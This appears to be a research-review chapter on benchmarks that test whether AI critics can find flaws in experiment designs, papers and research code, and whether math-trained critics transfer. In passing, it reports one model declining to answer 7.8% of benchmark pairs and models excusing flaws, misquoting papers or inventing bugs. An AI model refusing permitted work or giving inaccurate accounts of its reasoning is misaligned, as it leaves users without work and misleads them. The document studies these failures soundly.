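The main weakness of planted errors is that the rest of the paper still describes the original work. Suppose the invented study in the earlier example had tried 40 settings for each training method. A researcher plants an unfair comparison by changing line 2 to say that the standard method got only 5, but an appendix still lists all 40. A critic can report that the two numbers disagree without knowing why unequal tuning matters, and the benchmark would count this as finding a design flaw.

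Some benchmarks depend on such contradictions. Alharbi deliberately left the contradicting evidence in each paper, because without it no reader could have shown, for example, that a speed-up of 2.5× was wrong. Teo and colleagues call their benchmark the Contradiction Benchmark, and they value planted contradictions because these define clearly what a reviewer should detect. Such benchmarks are a reasonable test of careful reading, but they don't test well whether a critic understands experiments.

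*FLAWS* is less exposed to the problem. Its prompt forbade obvious contradictions between neighboring sentences, its filter removed many errors that directly contradicted other text, and its annotators saw no surface inconsistencies in the sample they checked. But subtler mismatches remain. In the paper on collusion, the results still come from the original formula, in which a bid doubles the score. A critic who worked out that the new formula could not produce those results would deserve credit, but would still be checking the paper's consistency.

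Removing every trace of a planted error is difficult because it would require new results. Nobody ran the collusion experiment with the weaker formula, so the researchers would have had to run it or invent plausible numbers. Tampered ML, by Ebadian and colleagues, uses experiment designs instead of whole papers, which leaves less text for an edit to contradict.

Planting an error by deleting a passage usually leaves no contradiction in the paper, but it changes what the benchmark measures. If a researcher deletes the description of a control group from a paper about a sound study, the study still had a control group. A critic that asks about the control group has found a gap in the report, which is valuable, but has not shown that the experiment was flawed.

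Contradictions left in a paper after an error is planted would bias a test of transfer toward a positive result. Checking mathematical solutions gives a critic practice at comparing statements, which could be enough to help it find planted design flaws. If a critic trained on mathematics improved on a benchmark of planted errors, researchers would need to read its explanations to learn whether it had understood the flaws or only noticed the contradictions. Critics trained on planted errors could also learn to rely on these contradictions.

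## Can models tell a sound experiment from a flawed one?

In Tampered ML, a benchmark of experiment designs by Ebadian and colleagues, planted flaws have less surrounding text to contradict. Each of its 1,858 pairs contains a proposal describing an experiment from a published machine-learning paper and a copy with one methodological flaw added. A model has to choose the sounder design.

### Making a flawed copy

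The experiments come from 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) selected for talks or spotlights between 2024 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, extracted the facts of an experiment, including its data, controls, tuning and metrics, and marked any detail the paper left out as unspecified. After these facts were written up as a proposal, Opus 4.6 planned a flaw and edited the text to include it. The median proposal is about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changes 2% of the text, or roughly 21 words.

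The edit can come with a plausible excuse. In the invented study from earlier, a flawed copy might include the claim that the standard method needs only 5 settings because its best settings are already well known.

Language models checked that each pair met four conditions:

- The changed detail differs from what the paper's researchers did, and doesn't match another version of the experiment that they also ran.
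- No single way of running the experiment would fit both proposals.
- A reader can detect the flaw without seeing the paper.
- Nothing in the wording reveals which proposal is the altered one.

The researchers allowed one repair for each pair that failed a check and discarded the pair if it failed again. They also removed pairs that some of their test models already solved, which lowers the scores, as it does in *FLAWS*.

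### Eight kinds of flaw

Ebadian and colleagues sort the flaws into eight categories. Six of them are:

- **Confounded comparison:** something else changes along with the factor under study, so the result could come from either.
- **Blocked mechanism:** the experiment removes the situation in which the method would be useful.
- **Measurement mismatch:** the metric or reference point doesn't fit the claim.
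- **Unfair comparison:** one method gets an advantage, such as more tuning.
- **Unmet theoretical prerequisite:** the experiment relies on a theorem or formal guarantee whose conditions no longer hold.
- **Data leakage:** the method uses information it should not have, such as examples from the test set.

The other two categories are degenerate comparison and circular evaluation. Confounded comparisons make up 20.5% of the pairs, unmet theoretical prerequisites 7.8% and data leakage 2.8%. Most of the categories concern internal or construct validity, which SPOT's list of admitted errors hardly covers.

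Unmet prerequisites are the category of flaw closest to mathematics, because a critic has to check whether a theorem's conditions hold. Ebadian and colleagues report that stronger models generally do better in every category, though the pattern is less clear among the very best models. If models judged unmet prerequisites much better than confounded or unfair comparisons, that would suggest their mathematical skill doesn't extend to experiments, but the researchers don't draw that conclusion.

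A small difference in accuracy between categories would mean little. About 145 pairs have an unmet prerequisite and 381 have a confounded comparison, so at an accuracy of around 75%, sampling error alone could produce a gap of about 8 percentage points. Filtering out easy pairs may also have removed more from one category than another.

### Why a model must be right twice

Models that compare two texts often favor one position. A model that always chose the first proposal would be right half the time if each pair appeared in one random order. Ebadian and colleagues therefore show every pair in both orders and give credit only if the model chooses the original both times. A model that always chose the first would then score 0%, and one that guessed at random would score 25% (0.5 × 0.5).

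They also report accuracy per order, which gives half credit for a pair that the model gets right in only one order:

per-order accuracy = share right in both orders + ½ × share right in one order

Claude Opus 4.6 was right in both orders on about 43% of the pairs, and its per-order accuracy was about 66%. It must therefore have preferred the original in one order and the flawed copy in the other on about 46% of the pairs, which make up most of its failures. It was wrong in both orders on only about 11%.

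The newer Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of the pairs. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but it declined to answer 7.8% of all pairs. Counting those as errors lowers its score to 73.5%. Longer reasoning improved every model the researchers tested at different levels of effort, although the gains shrank at the higher levels. Opus 5 at its lowest level matched or beat most of the other models at their best.

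When a model judged a pair correctly in only one order, the original usually came first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation but suspect that reading the flawed design first affects how a model judges the original. Several models were also less confident and reasoned for longer when the original came second, even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders.

### Scoring one proposal at a time

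A critic rarely has a corrected copy of a proposal to compare it with, so the researchers had models judge each proposal on its own, using a sample of 1,000 pairs. The models scored each proposal three times, from 0 to 100. A pair counted as correct if the original had the higher average score, and a tie counted as half.

Opus 5 scored 68.8% on this test and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.6%. Guessing would give 50%, as it would for per-order accuracy, so these scores are comparable with that measure and not with the 77.9% for both orders. Every model scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower than in the paired test. Writing a custom scoring guide for each proposal didn't close the gap.

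Even this test is easier than deciding which experiments to run. The scoring instructions describe 70 to 89 as "sound". If a model gives an original 74 and its flawed copy 71, the pair counts as correct even though the model rated both experiments sound.

### Flaws that models name and then excuse

A model that chose the original in only one order might have been lucky. To test this, Ebadian and colleagues gave a separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, the reasoning behind each of these correct choices and a description of the planted flaw. Opus 4.7 counted the flaw as identified only if the reasoning named the right detail, described how it had changed, and correctly explained why the change was a problem.

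The test covered 8,781 choices by 19 models. The models explained the flaw correctly in 85.5% of them, and in almost all the rest they criticized the right detail for a different reason. Opus 4.6 explained the flaw correctly in 801 of its 871 choices. So on 43% of all the benchmark's pairs, it explained the flaw correctly when the designs were presented in one order but chose the flawed design when the order was reversed.

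Ebadian and colleagues also read the models' reasoning in cases where they chose the flawed copy. Often the model had noticed the relevant issue but found a reason to accept it:

- One model observed that a flawed design leaked some information from the labels. It still preferred this design, because the leak was "explicitly disclosed" and the other design's procedure was unspecified.
- Another favored a flawed design because it followed common practice in its field.
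- A third model compared two designs, one of which left failed runs out of its win rate. With the original first, the model called this a red flag. With the original second, it praised the same exclusion for isolating the effect of interest.

In other cases, models repeated the flawed proposal's own justification, applied a real methodological principle in the wrong place, or criticized both designs without identifying the decisive problem. Some misquoted the original paper, supposedly from memory.

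The researchers don't report how often each of these patterns occurs. A model's written reasoning may also differ from what determined its choice. The reversals are firmer evidence because the researchers counted them, but they show only that a model could recognize the flaw in one order. It may have overlooked the flaw in the other.

### What hints reveal

If a model fails because it doesn't understand a flaw, a general hint should help little. Ebadian and colleagues tried four kinds of hint on 896 harder pairs, each of which at least one of three strong models had failed:

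- They told the model that one design had a flaw and asked which one it was.
- They also gave the category of the flaw.
- They left out any mention of a planted flaw, but supplied reviews of both designs with the criticisms sorted into critical, notable and minor.
- They combined all of this information.

All four hints substantially improved accuracy in both orders. Opus 4.7 did best with the full combination, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve further after being given the category. For both models, the second hint brought the largest additional gain.

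Ebadian and colleagues conclude that models often recognize a problem but give it too little weight. The first hint fits this explanation well because it adds no information about the experiment but rules out the unusual choice as a reasonable alternative. The reviews also fit, since they include opinions on how serious a problem is.

The effect of the second hint is less clear. Knowing that the flaw is data leakage could help a model decide which difference matters or find a problem it had missed. The first seems more likely in this test because the two proposals differ by only about 21 words, so the model has little to search.

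### Locating a flaw and weighing it

To criticize an experiment, a critic has to locate the flaw, by identifying the choice that causes a problem, and weigh it, by deciding how much the problem damages the claim. The paired test in Tampered ML makes locating easy and mostly tests weighing. A model scoring a single proposal has to do both, which probably explains part of the drop in accuracy. Inconsistent use of the 0–100 scale may also contribute.

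Finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution gives a critic little practice at judging how serious mistakes are. In the cosine solution, the critic gets full credit for answering "step 2", without deciding whether that mistake is serious or whether another is worse. The correct answer is "step 2" whether the mistake there is disastrous or is a trivial slip followed by a disastrous mistake in step 5.

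The ProcessBench task takes some judgment, because the annotators counted missing justifications as errors and a critic has to decide how much justification is enough. But the critic is deciding whether a step is acceptable, not how to compare a disclosed leak in one design with a vague procedure in another.

This distinction suggests how transfer could be partial. A critic trained on mathematics might become better at noticing that an experiment tries 40 settings for one method and 5 for the other, but still accept the explanation that the standard method needs no tuning. It might also treat every imperfection as fatal, because any wrong step was enough to reject a solution in its training. A benchmark that counts only whether the critic mentions the flaw would miss both failures. Tampered ML doesn't test either possibility directly, because Ebadian and colleagues didn't train any critics.

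### Real proposals and the threshold for rejecting them

Weighing also requires a threshold for rejecting an experiment. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR. Models saw one proposal at a time, without results, and classified its soundness as high or low. The labels come from the conference reviewers' soundness scores. The researchers kept only papers on which the reviewers broadly agreed and left out those with middling scores.

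Each of 12 models received a standard prompt and a strict one. The strict prompt told them to choose "low" unless the idea and the design were clearly strong. The table gives the percentages that three of the models, and all 12 on average, classified correctly:

| Model | Low-soundness, standard | High-soundness, standard | Low-soundness, strict | High-soundness, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
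| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0 | 96.1 | 89.1 | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2 | 97.2 | 72.2 | 66.4 |
| Average of 12 models | 26.0 | 91.8 | 80.1 | 36.2 |

With the standard prompt, the models approved an average of 74% of the low-soundness proposals. The strict prompt reduced this to about 20%, but the models then rejected almost two-thirds of the good ones. The average of their accuracy on good proposals and their accuracy on low-soundness ones was about 59% with the standard prompt and 58% with the strict one, compared with 50% for guessing. The strict prompt made most models more likely to reject proposals in general but did little to help them tell good proposals from bad. Opus 4.6 was an exception: its average rose from about 63% to 69%.

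The labels are less certain than those in Tampered ML. The reviewers had read complete papers, so a low score could reflect disappointing results that the models never saw. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals the researchers considered unsound. So the models' tendency to approve weak designs doesn't depend entirely on the reviewers' labels, although a single expert's opinion is also an imperfect standard.

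SoundnessBench uses only the labels "high" and "low", so its results can't show whether the models failed to locate the flaws or located them and judged them minor.

### How reliable the Tampered ML labels are

In Tampered ML, the correct answer is always the original proposal, which is reasonable only if the edit made the experiment worse. To test that, 92 people with graduate-level training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, one person per pair. They first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original. Then they saw the flaw and its explanation, and judged whether the flaw was real and serious.

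The reviewers considered 166 of the 210 flaws (79%) valid. The sample overrepresented pairs that strong models had failed, and those were less often valid. After adjusting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). A perfect judge of experiments might therefore score well below 100%, and Opus 5's remaining errors probably include some pairs where the original wasn't clearly better.

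Reviewers examined 79 pairs that the three strongest models in this check had all failed, and judged only 66% of the pairs valid. Some apparent failures are therefore answers that reasonably differ from the label.

The reviewers' first choices also show how hard the comparisons are. They preferred the original in 123 pairs and the flawed copy in 73, and were undecided about 14. After seeing the explanation, they accepted the flaw as valid in 46 of those 73 pairs. They may have understood something they had missed, or deferred to the explanation. If some of them deferred, the estimate of 86% is too high. Their first choices aren't a fair measure of human performance, though, because the sample favored difficult pairs and the exercise was mainly meant to check the labels.

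In most of the pairs they rejected, reviewers agreed that the edit had changed the method, but saw the new version as a legitimate alternative, a tradeoff, or a concern whose severity depended on facts missing from the proposal. They could locate the change and still disagree with the label about how much it mattered. A critic trained on such labels would sometimes learn one side of a dispute between experts.

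Real proposals are also harder to judge because they can have several interacting weaknesses and come without a matching version that lacks them. Ebadian and colleagues therefore regard the accuracies they report as optimistic. Each label in their pairs still rests on an identifiable flaw. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, instead labels 92 comparisons of AI safety proposals by which proposal experienced researchers prefer, so a model can give the wrong answer without having overlooked any particular mistake.

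### Cancer studies and the experts who read them

Outside machine learning, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a more favorable result. Four models answered a detailed questionnaire about 24 papers on whether a virus resembling the mouse mammary tumor virus causes breast cancer in people. For each paper, three specialists from a group of seven answered the questions that required knowledge of the field. The researchers then tested whether adding a model's answers to the specialists' reduced overall agreement.

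For GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano, it made no detectable difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave answers similar to the specialists' on most tasks, but they too readily classified papers as meeting the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. This resembles the tendency to approve weak proposals in SoundnessBench.

A model can pass this test more easily if the specialists disagree among themselves. At least two of the three gave the same answer in 310 of 336 multiple-choice cases (92%), but at least two would match 78% of the time if all three chose at random among three options. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. The researchers considered alpha misleading with so few people per question and designed their own measures instead.

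The models' most persistent problems in the study were judging a paper's methods and finding contradictions within it, but the researchers couldn't compare the models' error rate on these tasks with the specialists'. A single trainee with a background in biostatistics had answered the questions about contradictions and other matters that didn't require specialist knowledge. The study is good evidence that models can extract information and apply a given set of questions much as specialists do in this narrow field, but much weaker evidence that they can find flaws in a study's design.

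### A gesture study with only six people

*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) examines a single published paper about recognizing human gestures from a drone. Its authors recorded six members of their laboratory, used 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing, and reported about 99% accuracy. Varga argues that they probably split individual video frames at random, so the same people appeared in both sets. The system could then have learned how those six people move, and its accuracy on other people might be much lower.

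Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the paper, and all of them raised this problem. GLM-5 also pointed out that the authors had kept whichever version of their system scored highest on the test data. Both were valid empirical criticisms, and the models correctly explained why the reported accuracy might not apply to new people.

The agreement among the models is weak evidence, however. The prompt asked whether the paper was free from data leakage and directed the models to the evaluation method and two revealing charts. This is much like naming the category of flaw, a hint that helped models considerably in Tampered ML. Varga also didn't include a sound paper for comparison, so a model that reported leakage in every study would have done just as well. A second gesture study in which no person's recordings appeared in both the training and test data would have shown whether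 the models could tell the difference.

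## Is checking research code more like mathematics or more like judging an experiment?

If Varga is right about the gesture study, the mistake was in the code that split the video frames into training and test data. That code presumably ran without an error message, and its accuracy calculation may have been correct.

A crash stops a program, so nobody needs a critic to notice it. A logic error makes the program compute something its programmer didn't intend, such as an average that leaves out the last row. Programmers can expose such errors with unit tests, which run a piece of code on an input with a known answer. With a methodological error, the code works as intended, but the programmer chose the wrong thing to compute.

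### A leak that passes its tests

Suppose a researcher writes a program to predict from two blood markers whether a patient is ill. The program predicts that each test patient has the same condition as the most similar training patient.

| Patient | Set | Marker A | Marker B | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | 10 | 100 | Healthy |
| 2 | Training | 20 | 110 | Ill |
| 3 | Test | 12 | 109 | Healthy |
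| 4 | Test | 19 | 200 | Ill |

The researcher normalizes each marker by subtracting its lowest value and dividing by its range, so that neither marker dominates because of its units. The code does this before it separates the two sets:

```python
scaled = (X - X.min(axis=0)) / (X.max(axis=0) - X.min(axis=0))
train, test = scaled[:2], scaled[2:]
```

X holds the marker values, and `axis=0` makes the program treat each marker separately. Across all four patients, the range is 10 for marker A and 100 for marker B. The squared distances from patient 3 to the training patients are:

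To patient 1 (healthy): (2/10)² + (9/100)² ≈ 0.05

To patient 2 (ill): (8/10)² + (1/100)² ≈ 0.64

Patient 1 is closer, so the program correctly classifies patient 3 as healthy. It also gets patient 4 right, and the researcher reports 100% accuracy.

But marker B has a range of 100 only because of patient 4, who is in the test set. A doctor who used the program on a new patient would have only the training ranges, which are 10 for both markers. With those, the distances from patient 3 are:

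To patient 1 (healthy): (2/10)² + (9/10)² = 0.85

To patient 2 (ill): (8/10)² + (1/10)² = 0.65

The program now classifies patient 3 as ill. It still gets patient 4 right, so the accuracy without the leak is 50%.

The leaky code passes the obvious unit tests. No patient is in both sets, the distances are correct, and every normalized value lies between 0 and 1. The corrected code would fail the last test, because patient 4's marker B becomes (200 − 100)/10 = 10.

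A better test would change the values for patient 4, who is in the test set, and check that the normalized training data stay the same. A programmer who knows that test data must not influence training can write this test in a few lines. Running it is as mechanical as checking a step in a derivation, but suspecting that normalization might leak test data takes knowledge of how experiments go wrong.

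Judging how much the leak matters does too. If thousands of patients were divided at random, the ranges would usually be about the same with or without the test set, so the leak would do little harm. A decision tree, which compares one marker at a time with a cutoff, would make the same predictions either way.

Checking research code is most like mathematics when someone has specified what the code should do, and more like judging an experiment when the critic has to decide what it should do.

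### OpenAI's code critic of 2024

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, described CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. Most of its training data came from bugs that people had inserted on purpose:

- Contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to add subtle bugs, and explained each bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
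- They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not enforce this strictly.
- The same contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code.
- The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that this model scored highly.

The inserted bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. Raters agreed with each other less when they compared critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse in automated tests.

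Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs and 63% of the time on code with natural errors. The human critics were experienced contractors who took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. Preference is an imperfect measure of accuracy, though, because style also affects it, as McAleese and colleagues note.

They also found that critics that caught more bugs tended to invent more. To control this tradeoff, they had the critic generate 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total:

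total = reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticized

If one critique has a score of 2.0 and criticizes two passages, and another has a score of 1.4 and criticizes five, a length bonus of 0.1 per passage puts the first ahead, 2.2 to 1.9. A bonus of 0.3 puts the second ahead, 2.9 to 2.6. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training other models. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

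CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers.

This is weak evidence of transfer from code to other subjects. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT picked out, and reading the critique may have influenced the contractors. The researchers also do not report how a critic without the code training would have done on the same answers, so the ability may have come from the underlying model.

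### Bugs in whole repositories

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code, but coding agents can now open files and run programs across a whole project. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 20 open-source projects as they stood on January 1, 2025. The ground truth was 2,457 bugs already in the code that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

Agents asked to audit a whole project found less than 1% of these bugs. Reviewing a few files at a time raised recall roughly tenfold, but the best recall was still 20.8%, from GPT-5.6 Sol, and no model's precision exceeded 8.1%.

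Most of the unmatched objections were still correct. Paina and colleagues had a panel of models, drawn from the same ten, check a sample of the objections and told them to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input. The panel confirmed 84% of the objections that matched no recorded bug. A person graded 180 objections without seeing the panel's verdicts and, leaving out those that either found inconclusive, agreed with the panel on 93%.

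Code has a major advantage over research papers because a judge can often settle an objection to code by running it. When o3 raised an objection to a paper and it was not on SPOT's list, an expert had to decide whether it was right. Testing an objection about a missing control would require doing the experiment again.

Errors that resemble mathematical ones were also overrepresented in the agents' objections. Local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as code that lacks a branch for one supported format, made up 8% of the agents' findings and 18% of the maintainers' fixes. This looks like the difficulty with omissions that Litvak found in papers.

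The comparison does not prove that agents are worse at finding omissions, because maintainers probably fix the bugs that users run into, as Paina and colleagues suggest. The projects are also general software, so the benchmark does not measure how well agents find flaws in experiments.

### Methodological errors in research code

*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) checks scientific code for errors that make its results unreliable without stopping it from running. Large Claude models wrote 66 questions, each about one kind of mistake, and a small model with 8 billion parameters answers them for a given file. One question covers the normalization leak above, and others cover practical problems such as slow loops and results that change from run to run.

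The checker scored 97.7% on short test files written for these questions, but real code was much harder:

| Material | Who judged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-science notebooks, leaks during preprocessing | People | 65% | 100% |
| Data-science notebooks, repeated use of the test set | People | 80% | 18% |
| Code from 38 scientific papers, all types of error | A language model | 62% | Not measured |
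| Code from another 35 papers, all types of error | A language model | 54% | Not measured |

It missed every notebook in which the training and test data overlapped. Samsonau had used errors on the 38 papers to improve the questions, so the result for the other 35 is the fairer estimate.

On the 38 papers, precision was only 24% for findings labeled critical, which included data leakage. It was 68% to 72% for less serious findings, such as code that gives slightly different results on each run. This suggests errors that undermine a result are harder to identify than routine ones, but there were only 21 critical findings, and some concerned ordinary mistakes in training code.

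Ordinary program analysis can do better at finding specific types of leaks. Samsonau cites a 2022 tool that traces how data move through a program and identified three types of leakage with 92.9% accuracy on its validation set. Finding a precisely defined leak may therefore not require a language model, but the tool cannot find types of leaks it wasn't programmed to detect.

Samsonau's question about normalization also includes an instruction not to report a leak if a code comment marks it as intentional. This reduces false alarms, but the leak still inflates accuracy. Models in Tampered ML made a similar mistake when they accepted a leak because the proposal disclosed it.

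### When the paper and the code disagree

A critic can use a published paper as a partial specification of its code. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether models notice when a paper and its code disagree. In one example, the paper describes scaling and shifting a layer's values by two learned amounts, but the code first restricts both amounts to between 0 and 1, so it runs but implements a different method.

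The benchmark has 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code, taken from reproducibility studies and complaints users posted on GitHub. GPT-5 created another 543, mostly by altering code. A critic reads the paper and the code and lists every discrepancy it finds. The best of 22 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real discrepancies.

Models' recall was highest for mismatches where the code left out a step that the paper describes, somewhat lower where the code performed a step differently, and lowest where the code included an important step that the paper never mentions. Baumgärtner and Gurevych explain that a critic can look for each described step in the code, but code contains many details that no paper needs to mention. To find an important undisclosed step, the critic has to judge which details matter.

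This supports the idea that checking code becomes more like judging an experiment as the specification covers less of what the code should do. But the types also came from different sources, so some of the gap may reflect harder papers.

The objections were mostly right. The researchers checked the models' unlisted findings for 20 papers by hand and added all but the minor valid ones to the ground truth. Against this expanded ground truth, GPT-5 had 88.0% precision and 51.2% recall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 94.6% precision and 41.1% recall. The recall figures are probably too high, because the ground truth still omits any mismatch that the original reporters and all three models in this check missed.

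Models could also find some mismatches without the paper. When the researchers removed it, average recall on the real discrepancies fell by 19.2 percentage points, or about half. The models may have relied on summaries in the code's documentation or on papers in their training data.

Specialized coding skill did not appear to help. GPT-5 Codex, a version of GPT-5 adapted for programming, did worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini. Baumgärtner and Gurevych suspect that general reasoning and following instructions matter more for this task. However, the critic that Ryu and colleagues trained on research papers also improved at code review, which is some evidence that the two skills overlap.

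A perfect score on SciCoQA would not show that a critic can judge experiments. If the researcher with the blood markers wrote "we normalized all the data and then divided them into two sets", the paper and the code would agree, but the accuracy would still be inflated. SciCoQA also excludes ordinary bugs, and scicode-lint looks only for errors in code that runs, so neither can be used to compare how well a critic finds crashes, logic errors and methodological errors in the same research code.

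### The same task in code and mathematics

In *MR-Ben*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave models the same kind of task in mathematics, coding, logic and several sciences. The benchmark contains 5,975 questions with model-written reasoning steps. A critic has to locate the error in the steps and explain it, so guessing the right step is not enough. OpenAI's o1 models did well, while many other leading models of 2024 were far behind.

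ProcessBench and a benchmark of bugs differ in scoring and in the length of the material, which makes their results harder to compare. Using one format for mathematics and code removes this problem, although the questions may still differ in difficulty.

MR-Ben also covers the part of code checking that is most like mathematics. Its coding questions give a chain of reasoning toward solving a set problem, and the problem specifies what the code should do. The researcher with the blood markers had no such specification, and a critic would have had to ask whether the data were ready to be normalized.

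### Tests that reject correct code

Even a test that a computer can run is an imperfect ground truth. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems in which a model must fix a fault in real software without seeing the tests that grade its solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently.

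They found serious faults in the tests or instructions of 59.4% of these problems, or about 82. That is at least 16% of the full set, since they did not audit the other 362 problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the instructions did not specify. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions did not mention.

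*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) attributes many such faults to people treating their own implementation as the obvious one. The test that every normalized blood marker lies between 0 and 1 has the same weakness, because it fits the code its author had in mind and rejects the correct version.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

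Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro were too lenient and accepted incomplete solutions. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, engineers most often named this as the main fault, compared with 4.1% in a review by AI agents and a researcher. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews. A reviewer has to notice what a test doesn't check to find this fault, and the agents may have missed some of these omissions. But the engineers were also more willing in general to call a task broken, which could explain part of the gap.

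## Does training a critic on mathematics make it better at other subjects?

To isolate what mathematics contributes to a critic's skill, researchers have to train the critic on mathematics and test it on other material. Several groups have done this since 2025, mostly with exam questions in science and other subjects.

### Fourteen subjects of exam questions

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five process reward models trained only on mathematics. The test used about 150 questions from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general model, wrote many solutions to each question.

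They then compared two ways of choosing an answer from 16 solutions. Majority voting picks the most common answer. Weighted voting multiplies each vote by the score the process reward model gives to the solution's weakest step. Suppose three solutions choose A, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two choose B, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. Majority voting picks A by three votes to two, but weighted voting picks B by 1.7 to 0.7. If the process reward model can recognize bad reasoning, weighted voting should be more accurate.

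The table shows the accuracy of majority voting and how many percentage points each of three process reward models added to it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and LlamaPRM800K were trained only on mathematics, while VersaPRM was also trained on the other subjects.

| Subject | Majority voting | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +2.9 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
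| Chemistry | 58.7% | +2.0 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Biology | 75.4% | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | +0.7 | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Law | 35.9% | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Health | 63.4% | +0.1 | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| All 13 subjects except mathematics | 56.6% | +0.7 | +1.1 | +3.7 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gained the most in mathematics and the least in health and history. Its gains in physics and chemistry fell in between, probably because questions in those subjects involve calculation. This fits the earlier prediction that mathematical training helps most with errors a reader can find by recalculating. The paper's abstract also reports a 1.3-point gain in law for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, but that figure appears to belong to another model in the full results.

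The order of the bottom few subjects means little, because a single question out of 150 is worth 0.67 points. Even the 4.8-point gain in mathematics is only about seven questions. But the contrast between mathematics and the rest appears in all five models, each of which gained at least 1.7 points in mathematics and less than 0.9 on average in the nine subjects furthest from it.

### What broader training adds

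Zeng and colleagues built VersaPRM by further training LlamaPRM800K on 84,098 solutions to MMLU-Pro questions from all 14 subjects. A larger Llama model had labeled the first wrong step in each solution. It was given detailed definitions of good and bad steps and the correct answer, which would not be available for a research paper. The researchers checked 90 solutions by hand and estimated that about 75% of the labels were right. When they removed both the answer and the definitions, agreement on the solutions labeled correct dropped from 83% to 7%. Because they removed both at once, it is unclear which mattered more.

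The broader training more than tripled the average gain outside mathematics, from 1.1 points to 3.7. Some of the increase could have come from practice with the MMLU-Pro question format. To test this, the researchers trained one copy of LlamaPRM800K on only the mathematical part of the new data and another on a random selection of the same size. The copy trained on the random selection did better in the other subjects and slightly better in mathematics, so the variety of subjects mattered.

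In another comparison, which comes close to a direct test of transfer, the researchers gave VersaPRM's broad training to an ordinary Llama model that had never learned from labeled mathematical steps. This model did worse than VersaPRM in mathematics but about as well in the other subjects, so the earlier mathematical training seems to have added little outside mathematics. It might have added more if the broad training had not covered the same subjects as the test. The comparison also measures only how well the models help choose answers, not whether they can locate the wrong step.

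### A more favorable result from SCRIT

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, report much larger gains in science for SCRIT, a critic that writes out its reasoning. (The lead author is not the Tang who led the work on RefCritic.) SCRIT is a version of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct that learned from its own critiques:

- The model critiqued solutions to mathematics problems while looking at a correct solution to the same problem. Without one, it often approved wrong solutions.
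- It then corrected each solution and checked the correction. The researchers discarded the critique if the correction failed this check.
- They trained the model on 170,000 of the remaining critiques, this time without the correct solutions.

They also trained a separate version on 10,000 critiques of science problems. The test gave each critic a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and measured how often the final answer was right after the critic had made its corrections:

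| Training data | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 52.8% |
| Mathematics | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Science | 61.8% | 67.4% |

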